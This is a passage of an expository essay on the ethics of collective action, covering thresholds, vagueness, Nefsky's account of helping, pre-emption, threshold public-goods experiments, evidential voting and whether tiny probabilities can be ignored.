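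- The first-increment fallacy is to judge every step by the first. One pint in an empty cart may do nothing for the wounded men, but the 500th might still do something.
- The verbal vagueness fallacy is to mistake a vague word for a vague fact. Nefsky has used the example of a fish population's healthy ability to replenish itself. It may be vague whether a stock counts as "healthy", but the number of fish in the lake is perfectly precise.
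- The fluctuation fallacy is to confuse luck with vagueness. The catch that makes a stock crash may depend on chance events as well as on the number of fish taken, so nobody can know it in advance. That doesn't mean there is no such number.

This is a good answer for fish. Pain is harder because it has no agreed unit, and there may be no fact about exactly which switches make it worse. Hedden suggests considering every reasonable way of specifying which switches do, and counting an act as wrong if it has a lower expected value than the alternative on all of them.

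Suppose the agony at setting 1,000 amounts to 1,000 units of harm, and a torturer thinks that any number of the others, from 0 to 999, is equally likely to flip their switches. We could make the case precise by putting all the harm at a single switch, or by spreading it over 50 switches or all 1,000. Each way, the steps add up to 1,000 units and she is equally likely to be responsible for any step, so the expected harm from flipping her switch is one unit.

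She doesn't have to be that ignorant. If she thinks that between 400 and 599 others will flip, with every number equally likely, then:

expected harm = (harm at setting 600 − harm at setting 400) / 200

If the victim is clearly worse off at setting 600 than at 400, flipping a switch does expected harm, even if it is vague whether each step in between makes her worse off. But if a contributor knows that exactly 500 others will flip, all that matters is whether the 501st switch makes the victim worse off, and that question may have no answer. Vagueness, like a buffer, is therefore a problem mainly for people who can predict very accurately what others will do.

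### Neither better, worse nor equal

Hedden's proof shows that some outcome is not exactly as good as the one before it, but it doesn't show that any outcome is worse than the one before it.

Suppose someone can't rank a job in philosophy above or below a job in journalism. If the two were equal, an extra $100 a year would be enough to rank the philosophy job higher, but it usually isn't. Some philosophers say that such options are on a par, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal. This tends to happen when several things matter and there is no exact rate for trading one against another. A series of outcomes could then go from good to terrible even though each was on a par with the one before.

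In the original torture case, only the intensity of the pain varies, so its settings can't be on a par. Climate change is a more likely example of outcomes that are. A little extra warming makes some people less comfortable and others more comfortable, reduces food for some animals and increases it for others, and can affect which people are born. There may be no precise way to add up these effects.

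Hedden redesigns the torture machine to have the same feature. Each switch makes the pain slightly more intense, but also changes it from throbbing to burning or back again, and a slightly stronger pain of the other kind is neither worse, better nor equally bad. Each torturer can truthfully say that flipping her switch won't make the outcome worse, whatever the others do. Here is a version with four torturers, one of whom thinks it equally likely that none, one, two or three of the others will flip:

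| Switches on | Pain | Chance if she flips | Chance if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | throbbing, intensity 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | burning, intensity 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | throbbing, intensity 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | burning, intensity 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | throbbing, intensity 5 | 1/4 | 0 |

Flipping doesn't change the chances of the three middle outcomes, so they cancel out. It replaces a 1 in 4 chance of the mildest pain with a 1 in 4 chance of the strongest. Both are throbbing pains, so they are easy to compare.

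Hedden then applies a decision rule called Prospectism. Each way of filling in the missing comparisons while keeping the clear ones gives a complete ranking. An act is permissible only if, on at least one of these rankings, no alternative has a higher expected value. Flipping has a lower expected value than not flipping on every ranking, so it is wrong.

Miriam Schoenfield has defended a rival rule, which allows someone to choose either of two options if she is certain that neither will bring about more value than the other. This rule allows the torturers to flip their switches. The two rules also differ on a simpler case. Two closed boxes contain prizes that are on a par, a coin toss decided which prize went into which box, and a $5 note lies on top of the left-hand box. Prospectism requires taking the left-hand box, because it offers the same gamble plus $5. Schoenfield's rule allows taking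 either, because adding $5 to either prize would not make it better than the other.

It is hard to see why anyone should leave the $5 behind. But Prospectism sometimes forbids an act that the person knows won't make things worse, which Hedden grants is strange. He leaves the dispute open, concluding only that if Prospectism is right, consequentialists can condemn flipping.

Even then, whether flipping is wrong depends on what the torturer knows. If she thinks it equally likely that one or two others will flip, flipping is still wrong, because she is in effect comparing burning pain at intensity 2 with burning pain at intensity 4. But if she is 90% sure that exactly one other will flip, and otherwise expects two, flipping can be permissible. On rankings that count throbbing pain at intensity 3 as much less bad than burning pain at intensity 2, she will probably improve matters by flipping.

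### Infinitely many switches

Hedden also describes a threshold case in which the expected-value reply fails completely. Infinitely many people each have a switch. If only finitely many people flip their switches, everyone spends eternity in heaven, but if infinitely many do, everyone spends eternity in hell. Adding one to a finite number gives another finite number, so one switch can never make the difference, and each person's chance of being pivotal is exactly zero.

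Gibbard's sum doesn't apply to this case, which has infinitely many people, because it relies on getting from nobody to everybody in a finite number of steps. Hedden concedes the case and adds that people have no firm view about whether flipping would be wrong. Nothing similar happens with a finite number of people.

### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky thinks the search for a decisive step is a mistake. On her account, an act can help to bring about an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out two conditions. Pouring in a pint of water could help to relieve the men's thirst if, at the time:

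- it is possible that their thirst will not be relieved, at least partly because too few people pour in water, and
- it is possible that their thirst will be relieved, at least partly because enough people do.

Asker illustrates this with passengers using buckets to bail out a sinking ship. If infallible pumps are about to start, each bucketful is superfluous, even if the passengers save the ship before the pumps come on. If there are no pumps and the ship may or may not sink, each bucketful can help, although the ship might have survived with one fewer. Nefsky suggests that the reason to help is stronger when more is at stake, when the act plays a larger causal role, and when the chance of success is closer to 50%.

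The account fits the way many people think about voting. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes a supporter of Hillary Clinton who sees her vote as progress towards a Clinton victory without imagining that it will decide the election. If someone tells her that her vote won't make a difference, she may start talking about civic duty or showing support. Nefsky thinks the supporter's original view was correct. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, compare Nefsky's account with the expected-value reply for an evenly matched presidential election. An average vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result but, on Nefsky's account, a 50% chance of helping the better candidate to win.

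### Ms. Lavish and Ms. Green

Nefsky also argues against using expected value to explain people's climate duties. Nefsky's *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* describes two characters. Ms. Lavish heats an indoor pool, flies away for weekends and drives her SUV most Sundays just for fun. Ms. Green lives in a tiny apartment without air conditioning and gets around by bicycle and public transport, but occasionally drives her grandmother's old Toyota to the woods for a hike.

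Suppose one of Lavish's Sunday drives produces the same emissions and gives the same pleasure as one of Green's rare trips. The two then have the same expected value, so either both are wrong or neither is. If neither is wrong, Lavish can drive every Sunday without doing wrong. If both are wrong, Green does wrong by taking even a rare trip, a conclusion Nefsky finds far too strict.

Nefsky takes seriously the possibility that neither is wrong, because one drive may do almost no expected harm. Budolfson argues that if a drive pushes emissions over a dangerous threshold, somebody else's emissions would have done so an instant later. The philosopher John Broome replies that the atmosphere is chaotic, so even an instant's delay can change where a storm strikes. Nefsky answers that such changes are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out. She allows one exception, which she considers highly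 unlikely. If global emissions peak just as a threshold is crossed, nobody else would have crossed it later, and each earlier drive was pivotal.

A single drive is unlikely to change the outcome, but the expected-value calculation already includes that low probability. Greenhouse gas levels will peak somewhere unless they rise forever. If nobody knows where the peak or the thresholds are, a drive's chance of causing a threshold to be crossed is still proportional to its emissions, as Hiller assumed in estimating the harm of a Sunday drive. Budolfson's argument shows that the drive will almost certainly make no lasting difference, which defenders of the expected-value reply never denied.

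In response to the complaint about strictness, Nefsky would prefer what she calls an imperfect obligation, a duty to keep one's emissions low enough over time. Green meets this duty and Lavish violates it, although no single drive of Lavish's need be wrong. Similarly, Nefsky would accept an occasional cup of coffee that isn't fair trade, but not a daily habit. She is less certain about factory-farmed meat, since many people feel it is wrong ever to buy it without a strong reason.

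Nefsky is probably right about Green, but her objection is to a theory of duty, not to a way of measuring what an act does. Someone can accept that the two trips do equal expected harm and still think there is a limit to the total sacrifice anyone is required to make. Green has already made most of the sacrifice required of her, while Lavish has made none. Nefsky shows that some milder theories, such as those that let people give extra weight to their own projects, don't escape the dilemma because they still judge each trip separately. A limit on total sacrifice applies to a person's choices taken together. She also says that her argument probably won't persuade people who already accept expected value as a general guide to what they ought to do.

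### What counts as helping?

Asker tests Nefsky's account by the standards Nefsky applies to its rivals. One standard is that an account should provide a reason strong enough to outweigh minor inconvenience in all the cases that matter. Nefsky thinks the expected-value reply fails this test, partly because an expected difference can be very small. Asker argues that the prospect of helping can give just as weak a reason. New laws or alternative foods might do far more than shoppers to reduce animal suffering, and if enough shoppers gave up meat, producers might still find new markets. Refusing one chicken then has a small chance of making a small contribution. Asker sees no reason for this to count for more than a small chance of making a difference.

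Another standard is that the account should favor acts that could bring about the outcome. Nefsky objected that the altruists could satisfy theories based on solidarity by holding up a banner. But her own conditions refer to enough people doing a certain *sort* of thing, and it is unclear which acts are of the same sort. If pouring in a pint counts, so should pouring in nine-tenths of a pint. If any amount counts, the altruists have no more reason to give a pint than a drop. Nefsky could reply that larger contributions help more. Asker thinks this solves much of the problem, though it leaves open how much is enough to count.

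### Where is help most useful?

If larger contributions help more, the account needs a way to measure how much an act helps. Nye and colleagues argue that this measure must be the expected difference the act makes. Their "proportionality requirement" is that the strength of a person's reason to contribute is proportional to the expected benefits of contributing, other things being equal. They defend it by asking how people should choose between causes, while most of the literature covers only whether to contribute at all.

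In one of their examples, two people have been poisoned. Hardy needs one dose of antidote to survive and Vulnerable needs two. One rescuer has just fired a one-dose dart at Hardy, another has fired one at Vulnerable, and a third has one such dart left. She should obviously fire it at Vulnerable, who will die without it. Yet her dart would play a larger part in Hardy's recovery, since it would be enough to cure him by itself but is only half of what Vulnerable needs. The choice should therefore depend on how much an act raises the chance of a result, and the size of the act's part in producing that result is a poor guide.

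Their main example against Nefsky is a worker who can help unionize either the day shift or the night shift. The day shift needs three organizers. Three of her colleagues will volunteer if the state passes a childcare bill, which is 50% likely, and none will otherwise. The night shift needs four organizers, and she has a 50% chance of persuading three colleagues to join her.

| | If the colleagues come forward (50%) | If they don't (50%) | Chance that she is pivotal |
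|---|---|---|---|
| Day shift | succeeds without her | fails even with her | none |
| Night shift | succeeds only with her | fails even with her | 50% |

She should clearly choose the night shift. But both of Nefsky's conditions also hold for the day shift, since it may fail for lack of organizers or succeed because there are enough. If she joins either shift, its chance of success is 50%. Nefsky's account doesn't imply that she would be useless on the day shift. Nefsky could answer that joining the day shift would play a smaller causal role, but she has never said exactly how to measure that role, so Nye and colleagues have to reconstruct a measure from her remarks.

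They want to keep the idea of helping, but propose measuring how much an act helps by how easily it could have made the difference. A voter can then still think her vote has a 50% chance of helping to elect the better candidate, though it would help only to a very small degree. Her reason to vote is exactly as strong as on the expected-value reply. They think that accounts based on fairness, virtue or solidarity need the same adjustment. In an example of Nefsky's, three people find two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. Two of them put in $5 and $10, which buys three bars. The third has only a quarter, and a fourth bar would take another dollar, so neither fairness nor solidarity gives her much reason to put the quarter in.

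All these examples have sharp thresholds, and Nefsky designed her account partly for cases that may lack them. But the same problem arises in Drops of Water. Suppose one cart will probably take 900 pints to a thousand men, and another will probably take 300 pints to a different thousand. An extra pint could help in either cart, but it would probably do more good in the second, even though nobody can point to a man who would feel the difference. To choose between the carts, an altruist has to compare the average relief an extra pint would bring in each, which is a comparison of expected differences.

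## How do other people's choices change one person's expected difference?

An altruist choosing between two water carts also has to consider how the other altruists will respond to her choice. If she keeps her pint, the person behind her in the queue may pour one in instead. If others see her pour, they may follow her, or decide that the cart now has enough. The general formula for the expected difference leaves out these effects because it is based on the assumption that one person's choice has no influence on anyone else's.

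### Someone else would have done it

Venkatesh argues that pre-emption can make an act pointless even when its effects are large, using a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, a chemist, can take a job developing chemical weapons that, as with Glover's scientist, someone else will take if he refuses. If the other person would do equivalent research, George's expected difference is zero. The expected-value reply does not help here, because George knows he has no chance of being pivotal.

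Few people can be so sure that someone would replace them. Let *V* be the value of an act if nobody else would have done it, and *s* the chance that someone else would have done it equally well. Then:

expected difference = *V* − *s* × *V* = (1 − *s*) × *V*

Suppose a food bank needs a driver for a delivery worth $500 to the people who receive it. If a volunteer drives, and there is an 80% chance that another volunteer would have done it otherwise, she makes an expected difference of $100 through the delivery. She may also free the other volunteer for the evening, and if he would spend it on work worth $50, that adds an expected $40.

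The same factor applies to a contribution towards a threshold. One signer of the petition expected between 4,500 and 5,499 other signatures, which made hers worth 10 units. Suppose a canvasser with a quota to fill would have an 80% chance of finding someone else to sign in her place. Her signature is then worth 2 units, less than the 3 units of effort it takes.

If a replacement would achieve *r* times as much, the factor becomes 1 − *s* × *r*. Venkatesh notes that George's rivals might pursue more dangerous research than he would, as in Williams's original story. If there is a 90% chance that George would be replaced by someone who would do a ninth more harm than he would, *s* × *r* is 1 and his expected difference is zero again. If the rival would do even more harm than that, George reduces the expected harm by taking the job. He should be a little suspicious of his own estimates, because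 this conclusion is convenient for anyone who wants the job.

Venkatesh thinks pre-emption also reduces the effect of cutting one's own emissions. If people will eventually burn all the fossil fuel there is, the fuel one driver saves is left for someone else to burn. Cap-and-trade schemes, which require firms to buy a permit for each tonne they emit, have a similar effect. When one customer cuts back, her suppliers need fewer permits, and other firms buy the spare ones. Neither mechanism cancels the whole saving, since many emissions need no permit, some fuel may stay in the ground, and burning it more slowly may do less harm. Broome put the expected harm of a drive in an SUV at $1. If other people's emissions would make up for 40% of the saving, staying at home prevents 60 cents of expected harm. Some environmentalists avoid the problem with permits by buying them and never using them.

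The estimate that demand for one more chicken raises production by only 0.76 chickens already includes this kind of correction. It accounts for other shoppers buying less, so *s* is effectively 0.24.

Replacement is especially likely where firms compete closely. Venkatesh cites Iris Marion Young's account of the clothing industry, in which a factory that improved its workers' conditions would lose business to harsher rivals. AI developers face a similar pressure. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone. Later that year one of these companies, Anthropic, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a substantial delay in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei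 Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require international coordination. A rule that binds every competitor would prevent replacement, and Venkatesh likewise suspects that the answer to pre-emption is political.

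### When one contribution brings in others

A contribution can also make other people more likely to contribute. If it brings in *m* further contributions on average, each as useful as the first, then:

expected difference = (1 − *s* + *m*) × *V*

Someone who has a 30% chance of being replaceable and a 50% chance of persuading one other person makes an expected difference of 1.2 × *V*.

Even a promise can have this effect. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which groups of six had to raise a fixed sum over ten rounds to avoid a loss. For the first three rounds, a computer made three players contribute as much as possible and the other three nothing. The players who had contributed nothing were then richer, but they still gave much less than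 the others once they could choose. When players could announce non-binding pledges, far more groups succeeded. The richer players used their pledges to show that they would make up the difference, and the poorer ones trusted them.

Estimating *m* is harder outside a laboratory. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that in September 2026, major AI developers backed Amodei's public call to slow down. But backing a call is much easier than slowing down, and some of them might have backed a slowdown anyway.

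*m* can also be negative. If a fund for a new roof is nearly full, one more gift may convince the next donor that hers isn't needed. The same gift may convince her that hers could matter if the fund had seemed unlikely to reach its goal. The effect depends on how the gift changes her chance of being pivotal. Economists study this with games.

### A game with a known threshold

*Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) analyzes a game in which each player either makes a fixed contribution or doesn't, and everyone benefits if enough players contribute. Suppose five players have one token each and choose at the same time whether to give it up. If at least three do, all five receive three tokens each. If fewer do, the contributors lose their tokens and get nothing in return.

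A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only her own. One equilibrium here is for exactly three people to contribute. Each of the three is pivotal, and if she withdrew she would save one token but lose three. The other two have no reason to contribute, because a fourth token would change nothing. A known threshold can therefore make every contribution decisive, which almost never happens in a large election.

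But the players may not reach that outcome. Nobody contributing is also an equilibrium, since a single token would not meet the threshold. And ten groups of three could meet it, but the rules don't specify which one should.

Players who can't agree on who should contribute may each do so with some probability. This is an equilibrium only if contributing and holding back are equally good for each of them. If *c* is the cost of contributing and *v* is what success is worth to one player, that requires:

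P(pivotal) = *c*/*v*

Here *c*/*v* is 1/3, and each player has a 1 in 3 chance of being pivotal if everyone contributes with a probability of about 62%. The group then succeeds about 72% of the time. A probability of 38% also gives each player a 1 in 3 chance of being pivotal, but it is unstable, because if people contributed slightly less often, contributing would stop being worthwhile.

Someone who cares about all five players has a much stronger reason to contribute. Success is worth 15 tokens to the group, so a contribution that costs one token and has a 1 in 3 chance of securing success is worth five. More generally, when self-interested players are indifferent about contributing, a group of *n* can expect to gain *n* times what one more contribution costs.

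Palfrey and Rosenthal found that refunding contributors when the group falls short raises the expected number of contributors in this kind of equilibrium. They also found that such equilibria disappear as the number of players grows. If everyone in a group of 10,000 contributes with the same probability and the threshold is half, each person's chance of being pivotal is at most about 0.8%. Contributing at random could then be an equilibrium only if success were worth at least 125 times as much to each person as contributing costs them.

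### When nobody knows the threshold

McBride (2004), in *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty*, shows that for a large class of cases, a wider range of possible thresholds raises contributions when success is valuable enough and lowers them when it isn't. A wider range gives each contributor a smaller chance of being pivotal, but at more contribution totals. If the stakes are high, that smaller chance is enough to keep people contributing at totals where they would otherwise have stopped, but if the stakes are low, it isn't enough at any total.

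The five-player game shows both effects. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be any number from one to five. Whatever the others do, exactly one of those thresholds makes a given player pivotal, so her chance is always 1 in 5. The last two columns give the probability that each player contributes in the stable equilibrium.

| Value of success to each player | Chance of being pivotal she needs | Threshold is three | Threshold is anywhere from one to five |
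|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 1 in 3 | 62% | 0% |
| 6 tokens | 1 in 6 | 79% | 100% |

McBride tested this with students in Los Angeles, who played up to 30 rounds in groups of five that changed every round. When success was worth three tokens, contributions in the later rounds were a little over 7% higher with a known threshold than with the widest range. When success was worth six, they were slightly higher with the widest range. Both differences were small but in the predicted direction. Contributions moved as predicted in only four of the seven sessions where the range changed halfway through.

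The students also estimated how many others in their group would contribute, and McBride used each student's estimates to calculate their chance of being pivotal. Only 65% of their decisions maximized their expected payoff. Still, the probability that they contributed rose with their chance of being pivotal, from below a half when that chance was low to about three quarters when it was high.

McBride's players must give a whole token or nothing. When people can give any amount, uncertainty is less likely to help. Nitzan and Romano (1990), in *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost*, found that groups then often provide too little in every equilibrium, and always do so if the uncertainty is large enough.

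In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) ran a larger experiment to find how much uncertainty about a threshold is too much for collective action. They put 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. The threshold averaged 150 chips, so a group couldn't reach it with cheap chips alone. Students made non-binding proposals and pledges, then bought their chips, and then a computerized wheel picked the threshold.

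An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 she gets back. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range *W* chips wide, and the group's total is already within that range, one more chip has a 1/*W* chance of saving her €15. Buying it is in her own interest if:

€15/*W* > €0.95, or *W* < 15.8

For the group, the chip costs only €0.50 after everyone's returns and has the same chance of saving €150, so it is worth buying at every range the experiment used.

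| Threshold | Expected saving for the buyer | Expected saving for all ten | Groups that avoided the loss | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 if pivotal | €150 if pivotal | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | €15 | 4 of 10 for certain | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | €7.50 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | €5 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | €1.50 | none | 18% |

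In the second row, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. Cooperation collapsed between the second and third rows, which is where buying the expensive chips stops being in a student's own interest. In the last row, one group reduced its risk by 7%, and most students bought either ten chips or none.

The savings in the table apply only once a group's total has reached the bottom of the range. Nearly all the groups in the last three rows fell short of that, and in those groups a generous student who bought one more chip would still not have reduced the risk. Other people's selfishness increased the difference a generous person could make in the game with random contributions, but here it left her able to make almost no difference because the group was too far below the threshold.

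Later experiments suggest that uncertainty about the threshold doesn't always do so much damage. In Hurlstone and colleagues' 2025 experiment, groups of six had ten rounds to raise money, and players lost 90% of what they had left if their group fell short. When the threshold was $120, 90% of groups raised that much, but only 30% did when it could be anything from $0 to $240. Among groups that learned halfway through that it was between $108 and $132, 70% raised at least $120, although with ten groups in each condition this improvement could be due to chance.

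The same researchers then ran a similar game with 750 people in groups of five, described in Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. When the average threshold was 100 tokens, half of what the group had, uncertainty about the threshold did not significantly change contributions. When the average was 150, three quarters of the group's tokens, uncertainty reduced the share of groups reaching 150 from 64% with a known threshold to 28%.

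### A vote as evidence

Other people's choices can also resemble one's own even when neither influences the other. Philosophers disagree about whether this resemblance should affect what a person does.

According to causal decision theory, a person should judge an act by what it would bring about. She holds fixed everything the act can't influence, including the choices of strangers, and compares the expected results. According to evidential decision theory, she should judge an act by how good an outcome she would expect if she learned that she had done it. She weights each outcome by its probability given that she acts, so an act can gain value from an outcome it doesn't cause.

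*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* (Fullhart 2024) starts from a game by David Lewis. Two people in separate rooms each decide whether to take $1,000, and each gets a million dollars if the *other* doesn't take it. Taking the $1,000 leaves a player $1,000 better off whatever the other does, so a self-interested causal decision theorist takes it. But if the players think alike, one player's choice to leave the money is evidence that the other will leave it too. A self-interested evidential decision theorist leaves it if the chance that they choose alike is more than 50.05%.

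Fullhart applies this to a voter in New Jersey, where forecasters gave one candidate, here called Daisy, well over a 99% chance of winning the state. A vote for Daisy there will almost certainly not affect the result. But people with similar backgrounds and views tend to make similar choices. If the New Jersey voter turns out, similar people in swing states are slightly more likely to turn out too, so Daisy is slightly more likely to win the presidency.

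Suppose a million people like her live in swing states, and she already knows as much about their turnout as she would from seeing 10,000 of their decisions. Her own decision is one more observation. If she votes rather than staying at home, she should expect turnout among them to be higher by about one in 10,000, or 100 votes. If a swing-state vote is worth $7,500, as in the earlier example, those votes are worth $750,000, compared with perhaps $75 for the direct effect of her own vote. An evidential theorist should also subtract the value of the time the 100 people spend voting, but at $20 each that is only $2,000.

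The example also bears on the objection that one vote is trivial evidence compared with polls and past results. Polls reduce how much her vote indicates about each other voter, but there are so many other voters that the total effect can still be large. Fullhart adds that information about other voters can show how similar they are to her, which makes her choice better evidence. A harder objection is that whatever brings out Daisy's supporters may also bring out her opponents. Fullhart thinks the two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly. That seems right, but partial cancellation could still remove most of the $750,000, and if her opponents respond more strongly, her vote is evidence of a worse outcome.

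How much evidence her vote gives about other people's votes also depends on why she votes. If she votes because she has read an argument about evidential decision theory, her vote is evidence mainly about other people who have read it. And if she already knows her motives, she may have most of that evidence before she chooses.

A causal theorist can accept the $750,000 calculation and still reject the conclusion. People in swing states will vote or stay at home for their own reasons. If the New Jersey voter stays at home, she loses some evidence that they will vote, but Daisy doesn't lose any of their votes. Evidential theorists point out that two of their followers would each win a million dollars in Lewis's game, while two causal theorists would get $1,000 each. Discussing a closely related puzzle, Lewis answered that the causal theorists had worse opportunities and chose the best option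 available to them. Each was playing with someone who was going to take the $1,000, so a causal theorist who left it would have got nothing.

Fullhart also accepts that, on the evidential view, a voter should sometimes vote for the worse candidate. Suppose an undecided voter chooses more or less at random and finds that the candidate she votes for always loses. Her vote for the worse candidate would then be evidence that the better one will win, so she should vote for the worse one. It is hard to believe that this is a good way to help the better candidate.

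Fullhart's argument gives the New Jersey voter a different reason to vote but does not increase her expected difference, because the expected difference is a causal quantity. A causal theorist can still use her own inclinations to predict what others will do. If she feels like staying at home because Daisy looks safe, many of Daisy's other supporters may feel the same, which would make the race closer than it looks and her vote more likely to be pivotal.

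## Is it reasonable to act on a very small probability?

According to the expected-value reply, a swing-state vote can be worth thousands of dollars even though its chance of deciding a presidential election is only about 1 in 10 million. Many people think that a chance of one in many millions should be treated as zero. Parfit (1981) observed that if they are right, someone who wants to do the most good has no reason to vote, support a revolutionary movement or contribute to many other public goods.

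Nefsky's objection is milder. She suspects that the expected harm of one of Ms. Lavish's Sunday drives is too small to outweigh its pleasure, which is probably right if Broome's figure of $1 is correct. She adds that signing petitions and joining protests raise a similar problem. She is questioning what the calculation will show, not the method, so her objection may hold for drives but not for votes.

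Nefsky also imagines a thousand torturers with a single victim. Each flips a switch that adds a fifth of a barely noticeable pain and gets a pleasant back massage in return, so expected value reasoning seems to justify each one's act. In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*, Chappell replies that it does so only if the massages together do more good than the victim's suffering does harm. Anyone who still objects is objecting to letting many small pleasures outweigh one person's agony, which would be just as troubling if one torturer flipped all the switches.

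### Parfit's nuclear engineers

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argued that the smallness of a chance is not by itself a good reason to ignore it. He granted that someone whose act carries a one-in-a-million risk of causing a single death might be irrational to worry about it. Hardly anyone would say the same of a nuclear engineer whose act carries an equally small risk of killing a million people.

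He also considered what would happen if engineers ignored every chance of one in a million or less. Suppose each of a reactor's critical components has a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. With 100 reactors and 100 such components in each, the world runs this risk 10,000 times a day. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63% after 100 days and 97% after a year.

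The stakes in an election are also high, but the small chances don't add up in the same way. Components fail separately, whereas a tied election makes every voter pivotal at once, so having more voters doesn't make it more likely that someone will be pivotal. Even a person who votes in 15 presidential elections, with a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding each one, has only a 1 in 4 million chance of ever deciding one.

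Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that when people think about a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. This is persuasive for someone who will face hundreds of moderate risks, because good and bad luck will tend to average out, but fifteen votes are far too few for that to happen.

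### Ignoring chances below a cutoff

Some philosophers think Parfit's engineers merely set their cutoff too high. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Nicholas Smith defends a similar rule, often called Nicolausian discounting after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli.

Bernoulli introduced the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes *n* tosses, which has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance, the player wins $2ⁿ. Each possible length of game therefore adds $1 to the expected prize. A game can last any number of tosses, so the expected prize is infinite, yet few people would pay even $50 to play. If we ignore outcomes with a chance below one in a million, only games of up to 19 tosses count, and the expected prize falls to about $19.

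Ignoring probabilities below one in a million would rule out voting for president, while ignoring only those below one in a trillion would not, and it is hard to see what could justify picking one cutoff over the other. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who use a cutoff become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one if both fall below it. An engineer with a cutoff of one in a million would see no point in replacing a part that has a 1 in 2 million chance of failing with one that has a 1 in 2 billion chance. A cutoff also makes people indifferent to how bad the ignored outcome would be.

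The rule also depends on how finely people divide up the possibilities. In a raffle with 2 million tickets and a different prize for each, every result has a chance below one in a million, but a ticket holder shouldn't ignore all of them. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that supporters of the rule need a way to tell such lotteries from the ones they want to dismiss, and that one kind of procedure for doing this brings back the extreme verdicts they wanted to avoid.

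The version that matters most for threshold cases tells people to ignore a small chance of *making a difference*. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, shows that this version can lead people in a circle. Suppose, unrealistically, that a donor ignores any chance below 2%, and that there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI. She can give to one of three projects:

| Project | Lives saved now | Chance of catastrophe |
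|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | 2 | 5% |
| AI safety only | 0 | 3% |
| Mixed project | 1 | 4% |

She prefers the AI safety project to the malaria charity because a two-point reduction in risk is large enough to count. She prefers the malaria charity to the mixed project because she ignores the one-point difference in risk and the charity saves two lives instead of one. But she also prefers the mixed project to the AI safety project, because she again ignores a one-point difference and the mixed project saves a life, so whichever project she picks, she prefers another.

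### When many people each have a tiny chance

Kosonen's main objection concerns groups. In the example, an asteroid will almost certainly hit Earth unless someone stops it. Many people each control a defense system that has a tiny chance of stopping it, and each would have to make a small sacrifice to try.

Suppose there are 100,000 systems for stopping an asteroid, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of success. If everyone tries, there is a 63% chance that at least one system will work. If every operator ignores chances below 1 in 10,000, nobody tries and the asteroid hits. An operator who maximizes expected value and expects everyone else to try will try too. She has about a 1 in 270,000 chance of being the only one to succeed, so in a world of 8 billion people her attempt saves about 29,000 lives in expectation.

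The operators who stay at home aren't selfish, and they all agree that the asteroid would be terrible. Kosonen argues that people who use a cutoff can avoid this result only by asking whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. They could keep lowering the cutoff until such cases disappear, or they could assess everybody's choices together. Monton and Smith already do something similar for one person's choices over time.

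Assessing the group has odd consequences, though. The operator should now try to stop the asteroid because 99,999 others have the same opportunity. If she were the only operator, she would have a higher chance of saving the world, 1 in 100,000, but under this rule she should not try. Who belongs to the group is also unclear. Leaving out future generations or inhabitants of other planets could recreate the problem between those left out and everyone else, but including them makes a person's choice depend on facts she could never discover.

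Kosonen concludes that a cutoff for small probabilities gives people no good excuse for ignoring large risks to humanity. Applying the cutoff to each person separately leads to disasters that everyone could have seen coming, and applying it to the group often won't rule out an individual's contribution. Kosonen cites estimates that a $10,000 donation to AI safety research would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion, but $1 billion from many donors would lower it by 1 in 100,000.

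### Pascal's mugging

Maximizing expected value also leads to problems when probabilities are very small. Kosonen describes Pascal's mugging, a case by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A stranger asks a woman for a little money and promises to use magic to give her a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension in return. She doesn't believe him, but if she thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that he is telling the truth, paying him brings her 1,000 happy days in expectation. If she thinks the chance is lower, he can promise more. Someone who maximizes expected value, and puts no upper limit on how good an outcome can be, seems to have to pay.

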